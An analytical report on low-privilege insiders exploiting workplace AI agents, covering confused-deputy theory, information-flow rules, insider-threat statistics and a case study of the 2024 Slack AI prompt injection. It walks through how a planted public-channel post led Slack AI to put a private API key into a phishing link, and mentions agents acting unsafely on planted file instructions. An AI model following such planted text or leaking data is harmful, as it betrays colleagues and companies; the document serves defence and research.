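# Low-privilege insiders as the threat model for workplace AI agents

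## What the attacker can do, and how an agent changes it

A workplace agent is an AI system that reads an organisation's messages, files or records and can use tools to search, summarise, post replies, edit documents and update records. Companies give such agents wide access because an assistant cannot answer questions about files it cannot open. A low-privilege insider is an employee, contractor or guest with a valid login to the same workspace, who can write text there but cannot read the information he wants. The agent reads what he writes and has access that he lacks, so it may give him that information or do something on his behalf that the company never allowed him to do.

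A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what he can do and know, what he wants, and what the defenders are protecting. A low-privilege insider starts with more access and knowledge than a stranger who plants text on a web page. He may know the project names and which colleague handles payroll, and posting messages is part of his job.

### Reading, writing and invoking

Workplace products such as Slack and Microsoft Teams control access to a company's communication in similar ways. The outermost boundary is the tenant, the company's own instance of the product, with its own members and administrators. Within it, public channels are open to every full member, and private channels are open only to people who have been added. Guests are outsiders, often contractors or clients, and an administrator gives them access to a few channels. Each shared file has its own list of who can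 view or edit it, which may not match the membership of the channel where the link was posted.

In a reply about its Slack AI product, Slack said that all members can search and view messages in public channels, including channels they have not joined (quoted in Willison, 2024, *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*).

Membership combines three permissions that we need to distinguish here: reading something, writing something that others will read, and invoking a program, which means asking it to do work. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, calls these modes of access observation, modification and invocation. Biba treats invocation as a special case of modification, because invoking a program changes what it does next.

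Without an agent, permission to write does little for someone who lacks permission to read. A contractor who can post in the general channel but can't open the payroll folder would need a colleague to read his message, find it reasonable, and send him the file. An agent that reads the channel and can open the folder removes the need for that colleague, and also removes the colleague's judgement about who is asking and why.

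### Planted text and borrowed authority

Indirect prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the language model. Greshake and colleagues planted text in sources that a model would retrieve while an innocent user was using it. They steered both Bing's GPT-4 chat and applications they had built themselves this way. They listed web pages, emails, imported code and stored documents as places to put such text.

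The weakness arises because a language model receives the user's request, the product maker's instructions and the retrieved documents as one run of text, and has no dependable way to rank them by origin. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) trace the problem to instructions and data sharing a single natural-language channel. They also point out that an attacker can do without instructions. If an agent copies an account number from an invoice into a payment, a false number is enough. An insider who can edit a shared supplier list could plant a false number in the same way.

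The attack is harder to define, let alone filter, in workplace text because colleagues' messages are full of genuine requests. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, object to definitions that count any instruction in data as an attack. A line asking an agent to delete a file may be housekeeping or sabotage, depending on who wrote it and what the user is trying to do. They use the term indirect prompt injection only when the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

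Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) give a short proof in *Conflux* that reading a document's text more carefully is not enough to tell whether the action it requests is authorised. If two documents have identical wording but only one was written by someone entitled to the requested action, a deterministic defence that sees only the wording and the user's request must give the same verdict on both. It therefore either allows the unauthorised action or refuses the legitimate one. The documents differ in their authorship, which is recorded in the workspace's records, outside the text.

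So the question becomes whose authority the agent lends to the text, rather than what the text says. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority leads it to use. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's staff wanted a compiler (a program that translates source code) to record statistics about its own use, so they gave it permission to write files in the system directory where it was stored. That directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, which destroyed the billing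 data.

Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and the licence from its operators, and had no means of marking which one it meant to use for which file. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the pattern to four clauses. Write Priv(X) for the set of privileges that X holds. A user U and a deputy D form a confused deputy, for some privilege p, when:

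1. p is not in Priv(U);
2. p is in Priv(D);
3. U sends D a request;
4. D exercises p as a consequence of that request.

An agent fits this pattern, with two differences. First, the compiler erred at one kind of step, opening a file whose name a user had supplied, while an agent chooses its next step from whatever text is in front of it, so any message it retrieves may lead it into error. Second, the clause about a request fits planted text only loosely. An insider can leave a paragraph in a shared document without sending the agent anything, and the paragraph changes the result when a colleague makes a request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) covers this case by treating prompt injection as a bypass of authorisation, a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content gains the authority of the human user.

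### Two ways in, and three conditions for a leak

The insider can write something that a colleague's agent will later read, or send a request directly to an agent that the whole team shares. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a scoping review, finds both in the research literature. In safety evaluations, content from coworkers or customers has made one user's agent act against that user's purpose. In settings with several users, assistants have sometimes prioritized the instruction of the person with less authority.

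An insider may not need to trick the agent, only to ask it directly. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent that helps developers across a company and runs on the company's own credentials. A developer with no access to a code repository asks the agent to fetch something from it, and the agent does. Every component works as designed. The problem is the agent's acting authority, which is the set of permissions it uses in a session. These may belong to the user making the request, the agent's builder, or a service account (an account for a program rather than a person).

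Goel's remedy is the on-behalf-of token, a credential that limits the agent to what the asking user may do, but it requires more administration. Hardy's colleagues had tried something similar, adding a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" between the user's authority and its own, and soon found that some applications needed more than two hats. An on-behalf-of token stops a developer from using the agent to reach a repository he cannot open. It does not stop an attack through planted text, because the agent is then already using the permissions of the colleague who asked.

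Girrens and Wang's design has the reverse gap. It is meant to stop attacks through planted text and assumes that the user's own query is trustworthy, so it doesn't cover attacks typed by the user. That assumption is fair for an assistant with one owner, but when a team shares the agent, one of its users may be untrustworthy.

By either way in, information leaks to the insider only if three things hold:

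- **Write access.** He can write into something the agent reads. A request typed to a shared agent counts.
- **An authority gap.** The agent's acting authority exceeds his own, so that it can open at least one thing he cannot.
- **A return path.** Information can get from the agent back to him, through a shared folder, a reply in a channel or an outside link.

These closely resemble the three elements that *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, wrote for people who connect an assistant to tools they choose themselves. One of his examples is a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub that supplied all three elements by itself. It could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone may file, and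 it could publish proposed changes.

Each element changes when the attacker is an insider. Private data now includes a file that half the company can open, if the attacker is a contractor who cannot. Untrusted content now includes posts by people who work at the company. The attacker can also get the data without it leaving the company. Willison reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws he lists, usually by closing the outward channel. Blocking links to unknown websites stops an outsider from collecting the data, but an insider can still collect it through channel replies and shared folders, which the product is designed to use.

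Even when all three conditions for a leak are met, the model may still decline to carry it out. How often it declines varies with the model and the set-up, and has to be measured. In a small experiment by Goel, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 behaved unsafely in nine of ten runs when the files it read contained planted instructions. Ten runs on a model that OpenAI has since replaced are weak evidence about today's rates, but in that set-up a capable model's judgment did little to prevent unsafe behavior. An attacker who only wants the agent to do something, such as change a record or delete a file, needs just write access and an authority gap, because he does not have to receive anything.

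### The secrecy rule and the integrity rule

Military computing faced a version of this attacker half a century ago. Early time-sharing systems could keep users' programs apart, but Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* recounts that they could not stop a user with a low clearance from tricking a Top Secret user into releasing information through a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden function. The low-clearance user wrote the program, and when the Top Secret user ran it, it had that user's access. The arrangement is the same when a colleague's agent reads an insider's document, except that the insider writes a paragraph of text instead of a program.

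In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) defined a compromise as unauthorised access to information, and modelled running programs as surrogates for their users. The Bell-LaPadula model gives every program and every file a secrecy level. Purdue University's lecture *The Bell LaPadula Model* gives its two best-known rules. A program s may read a file o only if level(s) ≥ level(o), and may write to it only if level(s) ≤ level(o), so it cannot read up or write down. The rule against writing down, called the star property, applies to programs but not to people. The model's designers trusted a cleared officer not to hand out secrets, but could not trust every program he ran, since any of them might contain a Trojan horse. The Purdue lecture also describes the return path, in older terms, when it notes that copying a secret into a low file leaks nothing until someone without clearance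 reads the copy.

Biba's report reversed the levels to protect integrity, meaning that nobody has improperly altered a system or its data. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data of lower integrity than its own, modify anything of higher integrity, or invoke a program of higher integrity. Purdue University's *Integrity* points out that a program cannot leak a secret without reading it, but it can introduce low-integrity information without reading any. This difference explains why the insider matters at all, since someone with permission only to write can introduce such information from his first day.

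When an insider uses an agent to leak a secret, the agent reads his low-integrity text and then acts with higher standing, which Biba forbids. It then puts the secret where he can see it, which Bell and LaPadula forbid. A direct request to a shared agent breaks Biba's rule against invoking a subject of higher integrity. Ordinary workspaces enforce none of these rules. Their permission lists record who may open each item but don't limit where its contents go afterwards.

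Several recent designs restore the rules by attaching labels to everything an agent handles. As *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes, the labels record who may observe the data and what sources influenced it. A leak of this sort requires breaking both rules, so enforcing either one can stop it. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, can apply a policy that requires at least one rule to hold: data may go to people not cleared for it only if no untrusted text has influenced the decision. A manager could then deliberately send a salary figure to a contractor, but the contractor's own post could not cause the agent to send it.

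This interferes with ordinary work. Biba also described a gentler policy, the low-water mark, under which a program may read anything but its integrity level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. He admitted that it had "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program could shut itself out of its own files by reading a less trusted one. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt apply the same idea to people's permissions instead of integrity levels. They define an action as escalating privilege if anyone who influenced it lacked permission for it, so an agent keeps only the permissions shared by everyone whose text it has used. Their guarantee depends on a complete and accurate record of who wrote what.

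Girrens and Wang tested strict enforcement on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks. Labels and plan checks together reduced the success rate of one standard attack to zero. Turning on the label rules also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because the integrity rule rejected plans that passed outside data into consequential actions. Most of the work of an agent that reads colleagues' messages and acts on them requires such plans.

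### A contractor, a finance manager and a salary file

For example, a contractor who posts in a company's general channel might want to know what the permanent staff earn. A finance manager can open the salary file. The company has two agents: a personal assistant that acts with the manager's permissions, and a team agent with its own service account, an arrangement some vendors now sell.

| | General channel | Salary file | Invoke the manager's assistant | Invoke the team agent |
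|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | read, write | no access | no | yes |
| Finance manager | read, write | read | yes | yes |
| Manager's assistant, acting for her | read, write | read | – | – |
| Team agent, own account | read, write | read | – | – |

An administrator could justify every permission. The manager needs the file, her assistant needs access to whatever she needs, and the team agent has access to the file because finance wanted help with the pay review.

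The manager asks her assistant to go through the questions in the general channel and check which ones bear on the pay review. It retrieves the contractor's post along with the others, so he has write access, but only once she asks, because he cannot start the process himself. There is also an authority gap, because the assistant is working with her permissions. The return path is less certain. If the answer appears only in her private window, the contractor may have spoiled it but has learned nothing. In the table, however, the assistant has permission to post in the general channel, only because she has it. With that permission, all three conditions hold. If the company makes the assistant ask her before it posts, the return path is limited to posts she approves without reading closely.

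With the team agent, the contractor can ask his question in the general channel without waiting for anyone else. The agent reads his request, its service account can open the salary file, and the reply goes to a channel he can see. All three conditions hold by default, so he gets the figures unless the agent refuses. To refuse for the right reason, the agent would need information about who is asking and what that person may see, and its account's permissions include neither. The company could remove the account's access to the salary file, which would close the authority gap but end finance's use of the agent. Or it could run the agent with the permissions of whoever asks, so that the agent could not open the file for the contractor.

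That last fix works only if the agent keeps no memory of what it read for other users. Suppose it reads the salary file for the manager on Monday, keeps notes, and answers the contractor on Tuesday. On Tuesday it has only the contractor's permissions, but the salary figures are still in its notes. The Purdue lecture on Bell-LaPadula describes the same flaw, in which a program reads a secret file, closes it, drops to a lower security level and writes the secret to an open file. Each step is allowed, but the sequence leaks the secret. The solution there was to forbid a program from dropping below the highest level it had read. The equivalent for a shared agent is to keep what it learned from one person's files out of its work for another.

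### Four questions for every case

Real incidents and experiments don't fit neatly into a table with four rows, and makers and researchers describe them in different terms. Asking the same four questions about each one makes them comparable.

*Where could the attacker write?* It might be a public channel, a field in a record, a shared document or the agent's own message box. The answer shows how ordinary the attacker's initial access was.

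The agent might have used the authority of the colleague who asked, the person who built it or a service account. A fix for one of these cases may do nothing for another.

*What was the return path?* Some attackers get the information only when a colleague clicks a link, and others read the agent's reply in a channel. If the harm is an action rather than a leak, there may be no return path.

How much the attacker needs to know varies from case to case. At Tymshare, the user had to learn the billing file's name before he could use the compiler to do damage. Siu and colleagues assume that attackers know varying amounts about an agent's tools and current tasks, but usually not a company's exact security policies. The contractor who plants text has to guess what the manager will ask so that her assistant retrieves his post. If he goes to the team agent instead, he needs to know little more than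 that it exists.

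## What research on human insiders says about people with little access

CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has one of the best-known collections of cases in which employees harmed their own organisations. It began studying these cases with the US Secret Service in 2001, and its collection now holds more than 3,000 incidents, all of which ended in a conviction or a finding of liability.

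CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines an insider threat as the potential for someone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's critical assets to use that access, intentionally or not, in a way that could harm it. The main categories are fraud (altering or stealing data for personal gain), theft of intellectual property, sabotage of systems or data, and unintentional harm. The guide also lists misuse of authorised access, espionage and workplace violence.

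The contractor who wants the salary file fits this definition because he uses his authorised access, the permission to post, to do harm. Unlike him, most offenders in CERT's early case studies already had access to what they took or changed.

### Low rank, little skill, enough access

Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues (2004), in *Insider Threat Study*, examined 23 incidents that 26 insiders caused at banks, credit unions and other financial firms between 1996 and 2002. Fifteen were fraud, four were theft of intellectual property and four were sabotage. The researchers worked backwards from the harm in each case, using court records, investigators' files and interviews, two of them with offenders.

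Few of these insiders needed technical skill. In 87% of the incidents they used simple, legitimate user commands. Only 23% of them held technical jobs and 17% had administrator access, while 31% worked in service roles and 23% in clerical ones. At least 39% did not know what technical security measures their employer had.

A second study with the same main title, by Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012), covered 67 cases of insider fraud, mostly in US financial services, and 13 frauds by outsiders for comparison. Only six of the 80 cases involved someone in a technical job. Of the 61 insiders whose position the researchers knew, 31 were managers or executives and 30 were not. Managers' frauds caused a median loss of $200,106 and lasted 33 months on average, compared with $112,188 and 18 months for non-managers' frauds. Cummings and colleagues suggest that managers had better access to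 information and less supervision.

Employees of low rank can have a lot of access, so these figures are not necessarily evidence about people with little access. One non-manager in the 2012 study was a loan processor whose job let her read and change any loan record in the bank. She took out two legitimate loans, raised the amounts in the system and withdrew the difference, about $112,000 in all. She needed no special technique or access beyond what her job gave her. Slides on the early cases from Carnegie Mellon University (2006) describe the typical fraud offender as a non-technical employee outside management, but also note that many offenders had privileged access.

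The *Insider Threat Study* volume on sabotage (2005) examined 49 incidents and found, by contrast, that most offenders were former employees who had held technical posts. An agent that deletes files or changes records on request could supply some of the skill and access that sabotage used to require, although these cases are too old to test that.

All three studies start from harm that somebody noticed, so they leave out an employee who wanted the payroll file, couldn't open it and gave up. The research therefore supports the claim that ordinary staff with no technical training commit serious offences when they have the access, but it doesn't show how many more would do so if an agent made up for the access they lack.

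### How people got past their own permissions

Some insiders reached things that their own accounts could not open. In 26% of the incidents that Randazzo and colleagues studied, the insider used someone else's account, sat down at an unattended terminal or talked a person into helping. One man, who worked for a supplier of card-payment terminals, posed as a distraught employee of a merchant whose terminal had stopped working. The card company's help staff acted as confused deputies by giving him authentication information, which he used to credit his own card.

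Other offenders paid for access. In the 2012 study, an outsider offered a branch manager $1,000 for each customer account he disclosed. The manager refused until his father, who knew the outsider from prison, persuaded him. After the manager was arrested, he helped investigators catch the man who had paid him. Human accomplices are hard to find and may later give evidence. Only 13 of the insider cases in that study involved collusion. An agent that answers anyone who messages it would remove much of this difficulty, if it can be led to comply.

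The clearest figures on people with little access come from schools, where students have legitimate accounts but very few permissions. *Insider threat of students leading to increasing number of cyber attacks* (2025), from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, analyses 215 reports of personal data breaches that insiders caused in British education between January 2022 and August 2024. Students caused 57% of them. Stolen login details accounted for 30% of the incidents, and students were responsible for 97% of those, which is about half of all student incidents. Students guessed weak passwords or found them written on paper. In one college, a student used a staff login to reach a system holding information on more than 9,000 people, and viewed, changed or deleted their records. Only 5% of the 215 incidents involved sophisticated techniques.

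Like contractors, the students did harm by using someone else's authority, though the two groups differ, and the ICO reports that some students acted on a dare.

### What the current statistics count

The newest large count of data breaches is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. It counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised party definitely obtained data. Internal actors were involved in 12% of the breaches. That figure includes honest mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person or leaving a database open to the internet.

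Deliberate misuse is a smaller category. Verizon's "Privilege Misuse" pattern has 766 breaches, about 3.4% of the total, and even this overstates malice because the motive in 60% of them was convenience, as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work at home. Financial motives account for 33%. Verizon could identify the person's role in only 89 of the misuse breaches, and ordinary end-users were responsible for 54% of those.

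The internal share fell from 35% in the 2024 edition, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, to 18% in the 2025 edition. Verizon attributes part of the decline in misuse to changes in which organisations contribute data and in how well they detect malicious insiders. The share would also fall if outside attacks grew while internal ones stayed constant.

CERT counts former employees as insiders and Verizon counts them as external actors, which affects any comparison of their figures. The ICO counts a student who uses a teacher's password as an insider, whereas Verizon's web-attack category, in which stolen passwords are the most common method, consists entirely of external actors. None of these figures measures how often insiders used an agent to reach data they could not open themselves. They do show that deliberate insiders cause a small fraction of known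 breaches, which a company should consider when deciding how much to spend on defending against this attacker.

### Why the usual signals may stay quiet

Most insider programmes assume that harm comes from people misusing access they already hold. The early cases support that assumption, and it determines whom companies watch. Cummings and colleagues advise firms to limit employees to the access their jobs require and to pay special attention to accountants and managers. Gardner and colleagues recommend 22 practices, including stricter monitoring of privileged users and a baseline of normal behaviour for the workforce. Cummings and colleagues also describe a financial institution that banned printing, pencils and paper among its helpdesk and customer service staff, while supervisors watched them from a raised floor. These measures focus on people who can see the data, so a contractor who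 can see only the general channel would attract little attention.

Monitoring tools commonly flag people who download far more than usual or open files outside their role. If an agent does the reading, the contractor does neither. Suppose the finance manager's assistant retrieves the contractor's post and then opens the salary file. The access record shows her account, or an assistant acting for her, opening a file she is entitled to open and probably opens often. With the team agent, the record shows a service account that reads files for many people all day, so one more file hardly stands out. The contractor's own activity is a message in a channel where he posts every week.

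Randazzo and colleagues recommended recording the account, network address, action and time whenever someone reads, changes or deletes a data item. If an AI agent opened a salary file, this record would show which account was used, but an investigator would also need to know whose text the agent had read beforehand.

The closest practical test involved employees' own agents. CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* describes work by DTEX, a company that sells insider-risk monitoring. Its researchers used Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent that operates on a worker's computer, to copy Salesforce data into a draft email and, in a second test, to archive and transfer selected files. This took only simple prompts and 10 to 30 minutes of preparation. Monitoring could register downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but they might not stand out,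 particularly if the employee routinely downloads sensitive files. Without a record of the prompts, a company might be unable to tell whether the agent had malfunctioned or followed a malicious instruction. DTEX has a commercial interest in this finding, and it did not test text planted by a colleague. Planted text should produce an even weaker signal, because the activity would come from the account of someone who has done nothing wrong.

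Automated alerts did not catch most of the earlier offenders either. Among the 2012 cases with a known method of detection, audits uncovered 41%, and customer complaints, suspicious colleagues and other non-technical means uncovered 39%. Software played a part in only 6%. Colleagues could also notice planted text, since it sits in a channel or document they read. But most offenders in the 2012 cases were stealing money, and customers notice when money is missing. A salary file looks the same after someone has learned its contents, so the manager may never have a reason to ask for an audit.

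### What an insider has to lose

An insider takes risks that an anonymous stranger does not, because his employer knows his name and can suspend his account the same day, dismiss him, or hand his messages to the police. A post written to steer an agent is itself evidence, and the workspace records who posted it and when. The company may have a copy even if he deletes it. In the 2004 study, system logs helped identify the offender in 17 of the 18 incidents for which the researchers had that information. The offenders in the 2012 study received an average of 2.3 years in prison. One man told Randazzo and colleagues that he could no longer pass a background check and that his offence was the top search result for his name.

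He also said that he would not have entered his former employer's system if he had thought about those consequences beforehand. This supports warning staff, but deterrence has limits, since 65% of the insiders in that study had not considered what might happen to them. Another offender said he would never walk up to a car and try to unlock it, but "Online, it feels okay." Typing a question to a company's own agent probably feels even more innocent.

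The prison sentences are poor evidence of how likely punishment is, because Cummings and colleagues chose cases that almost all ended in conviction. They acknowledge that many insiders never face prosecution. Cases are difficult and expensive to bring, sentences are often mild, and companies dislike the publicity. An agent makes a case harder to prove, because investigators must connect what it did to the post that prompted it, which depends on what the agent's audit log records. They must also show intent, and a contractor who asked the team agent about pay can say he was only asking a question.

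Tracing also fails when an insider uses a false name. Verizon describes North Korean workers who use stolen identities to get remote technology jobs, and estimates that they have used about 15,000 identities, with a typical worker using three to five at a time. Most of the known activity raised money through salaries, and Verizon could not substantiate suggestions that the workers also give state hackers access. Still, they hold valid accounts and can write in the workspace like any colleague. If caught, they lose one job held under a stolen name, which is a much smaller penalty than an ordinary employee faces.

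### Four meanings of "insider threat"

Writing about AI uses "insider threat" for at least four different problems, which call for different defences.

| Who or what the phrase refers to | Who intends harm | Whose permissions open the data |
|---|---|---|
| Low-privilege insider who uses an agent | The insider | A colleague's, the agent builder's or a service account's |
| The agent itself | Possibly nobody | The agent's |
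| Employee who misuses his own agent | The employee | His own |
| Outsider with a stolen account | The outsider | The account owner's |

Security vendors and trade publications often use "insider threat" to mean the agent itself, which can be a threat without any human attacker. Today's General Counsel's *AI Agents Are an Emerging Insider Risk Companies Can’t Ignore* (2026) reports the view of Wendi Whitmore, chief security officer at Palo Alto Networks, that agents with authority inside a company's workflows can become insiders in effect. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) applies the idea to OpenAI's accidental intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Narrower permissions help against both an agent that misbehaves on its own and a colleague who manipulates it, but making the agent less likely to misbehave on its own would not help it determine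 which colleague may see the salary file.

The AI material in the updated insider threat guide from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, covers only the manipulation and deception of employees, for instance with deepfakes. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* points out that this leaves out the risk from AI systems inside the company.

In DTEX's tests, the agent has no more authority than the employee using it. It makes copying faster and may hide it among routine work. It may also find files that he can open but was never meant to. Wrong settings or access rights, in systems such as SharePoint, were behind 17% of the ICO's school incidents. Existing insider programmes are at least aimed at people like him, who misuse access they already have.

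CyberDefenders' *Insider Threats* calls an outsider with a stolen account a "compromised" insider. Stronger login checks can keep him out, but they don't stop a contractor who logs in legitimately. If the outsider does get into a contractor's account, he can post wherever the contractor can, and the agent will read his text as a colleague's. He does not risk dismissal, and his messages appear under the contractor's name.

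## Slack AI: a public message and a private channel

Slack AI, an assistant on sale in August 2024, answered questions about a workspace's messages in ordinary language and summarised channels. PromptArmor (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, showed that a workspace member could use a message in a public channel to obtain a secret from a private channel they did not belong to. PromptArmor sells monitoring of the AI features in other companies' software.

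The demonstration involved two workspace members, a developer and an attacker. The developer had saved an API key, a code that lets a program use an online service, in a private channel where she was the only member. The attacker created a public channel, also with no other members, and posted a message there containing instructions for a language model. When the developer later asked Slack AI for her key, the answer included a link and a pretext for clicking it. The link's address contained the key, so clicking it sent the key to a website the attacker controlled.

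### How both messages reached the model

Slack explains in *How We Built Slack AI To Be Secure and Private* that Slack AI fetched messages with only the permissions of the person asking, reusing the code behind Slack's ordinary search. It then sent the relevant messages to a language model with instructions for writing the answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model kept no memory between questions, so each request had to contain all the text that the answer would draw on.

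The developer had permission to read her own private channel and the attacker's public one, so one search returned both her key and the attacker's post. Slack AI put the two in a single request to the model, which applied the post's instructions to the key.

The attacker had no access to the private channel and did not need it, because Slack AI acted as a confused deputy and read the channel with the developer's permissions. He needed only permission to create a public channel and post there. Other members would see the new channel only if they searched for it, and PromptArmor points out that large workspaces have more public channels than people can keep track of. If he had posted in the general channel instead, people would have read the message and might have asked what it was for.

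How much the attacker had to know is less clear. PromptArmor says that an attacker need not know what confidential data a colleague has stored. But the planted message in its demonstration named the service the key was for, a detail a colleague might know but a stranger probably would not. PromptArmor inferred that an attacker might obtain secrets without naming them because the search results included other messages about API keys, but it did not publish a test of this.

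It also published no attack success rate (the share of test runs in which the agent performs the unauthorised action), though it said Slack AI was highly likely to follow a planted instruction. It didn't give an exposure rate (the share of runs in which the agent reads the attacker's text) either. Exposure rate matters a good deal for a search product, because a planted message that ranks too low in the results never reaches the model.

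### Why the leak needed a click

Slack AI showed each answer only to the person who had asked, so the attacker needed another way to get the developer's key out of Slack. A web address can contain extra data after the name of the site. A browser sends that data when it requests the page, and whoever runs the site can read it in the logs. Slack AI displayed links as clickable words, so the developer would have seen her key in the address only if she held the pointer over the link.

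In ordinary phishing, a stranger sends a message asking the victim to type in a password. Here the developer asked her company's own tool a question, and the answer included a link that already contained the secret. The attacker got nothing unless she clicked it. PromptArmor's second demonstration was closer to ordinary phishing. A user asked for a particular colleague's messages and received a link to the attacker's site, with no private data in the address.

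Link previews can leak data without a click, as Willison (2024) describes in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. Chat systems such as Slack automatically fetch pasted links to show a title and an image. If a chatbot posts a link with private data in the address, that fetch can send out the data before anyone clicks. Apps can turn off previews for the messages they post, a remedy Willison attributes to the security researcher Johann Rehberger. PromptArmor's demonstration did not use previews, so the attacker still needed someone to click the link.

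Tracing the leak would have been difficult. PromptArmor expected Slack AI to cite every message that contributed to an answer, but in the main demonstration Slack AI cited only the developer's private channel. The attacker's post did not appear on the first page of search results either. In the phishing demonstration Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel, and PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly random.

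### The argument over severity

PromptArmor reported the problem to Slack on August 14. Slack asked for more information the next day and received videos and screenshots. It asked a further question on August 16, and on August 19 it replied that the evidence was insufficient. Slack said the information in the first video came from a public channel, which any member can search, and called this "intended behavior."

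Slack's reply accurately described public channels, but PromptArmor's complaint was that instructions in a public channel could expose a secret in a private one. Willison wrote that the reply showed Slack did not yet understand "the nature and severity of this problem". He regarded the API key as only an illustration. He worried more about the number of places where an attacker could plant text that Slack AI might retrieve, and the range of private details that could end up in a link.

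Slack's misreading of the report may have been excusable. Its reply relied on the citation shown with the answer in the video, and that citation pointed to a public channel. Slack AI cited its sources erratically, so a reviewer who assumed the citation showed where the key was stored could easily have reached the wrong conclusion. PromptArmor credited Slack's security team with replying quickly and trying to understand the issue.

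PromptArmor disclosed the attack publicly on August 20, six days after its first report. It said it moved quickly because Slack had changed Slack AI on August 14 to draw on uploaded files and Google Drive documents as well as messages. An attacker would now not need an account if an employee downloaded a PDF with hidden instructions and uploaded it to Slack. PromptArmor had tested Slack AI before the change and had not tried this attack, but thought it highly likely to work. It wanted administrators to know that they could turn off file search.

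Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a security update on August 21, Slack (2024) said that "under very limited and specific circumstances" someone with an account in the same workspace "could phish users for certain data". It had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages* includes a longer statement, in which Slack describes an attacker tricking another user into sharing sensitive data with a phishing link. Slack did not explain in either statement what the patch changed.

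"Very limited" is a fair description of the circumstances the attack required. A colleague had to ask about the right subject, the search had to return both messages, the model had to follow the attacker's instructions, and the colleague had to click the link. PromptArmor's opening claim, that attackers could steal "anything a user puts in a private Slack channel", goes well beyond what it showed with one API key. But PromptArmor was right on the main point, and Slack's update accepted that a member could get data from colleagues in this way. The word "phish" also leaves out Slack AI's part in the attack. Slack AI put the key into the link, which the attacker could not have done because he did not have the key.

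Slack's report that it knew of no victims is only moderately reassuring, because it came within a day of the patch. According to Slack's engineering post, the company did not store search answers on disk, so investigators could have looked for planted posts but could not have checked old answers for suspicious links. The OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data*, an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, classes the case as a hazard because Slack fixed the flaw before any documented damage.

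### Whether the access rule failed

Akhil Mittal, a security consultant at Synopsys, told ITPro that the flaw could let unauthorised people see data, but the demonstration didn't break Slack's access rule. According to Slack's engineering post, an answer uses only data that the asking user can see, and only that user sees the answer. The developer was allowed to read both her own key and the attacker's public post, and Slack showed the answer only to her.

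Slack AI followed the rule, and the secret still leaked. The rule controls which messages go into an answer, but it doesn't limit what the author of one message can do with the contents of another. Ordinary search can follow the same rule safely because it would have listed the key and the post as separate results, each under its author's name, and the post would have looked like a strange message from a colleague. Slack AI merged them into one answer and presented it as its own. The second part of the rule was also meant to keep the answer private by showing it only to the developer, but that was no longer enough once the answer could contain a link to any website.

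Slack could have limited the search to channels the developer had joined. That would have excluded the attacker's one-member channel, but not a post in a channel that everyone joins. Employees would also have lost answers from other teams' public discussions, which are a large part of what a company-wide search is for. A policy like the one in *Flowsh* would be more precise because it would let the developer see her key but prevent an untrusted post from causing it to be sent to an outside site.

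Slack's engineers started from four principles. Customer data would stay inside Slack's infrastructure, nobody would train language models on it, Slack AI would use only data that the person asking could see, and it would meet Slack's existing security and compliance requirements. These principles protect customers from model suppliers, other customers and colleagues who try to read more than they should, but none of them addresses the risk from what a colleague writes.

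### What Slack has changed since

The access rule is still in force. Slack says on its current security page that its AI features use only data that a member can access at the time of the request. It has also added what it calls guardrails, two of which are relevant to the 2024 case. One is "context engineering", meaning how Slack prepares the text it sends to the model. Slack says only that this reduces the risk of prompt injection. The other is URL filtering to prevent phishing. The page gives no test results for either. The URL filter may be more dependable, because in 2024 the attacker could receive the data only through an outside link. Removing that link would have stopped the leak even after the model had followed his instructions.

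The guardrails also include content safety filters. By default, according to Slack's guide, these should block "prompt attacks", hate speech and other harmful material. Administrators can turn the filters off without turning off the other guardrails. Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* describes the filters as analysing users' queries, which helps against an employee who types an attack himself. In 2024, however, the developer was only asking for her own key, so a filter on queries would have let her query through.

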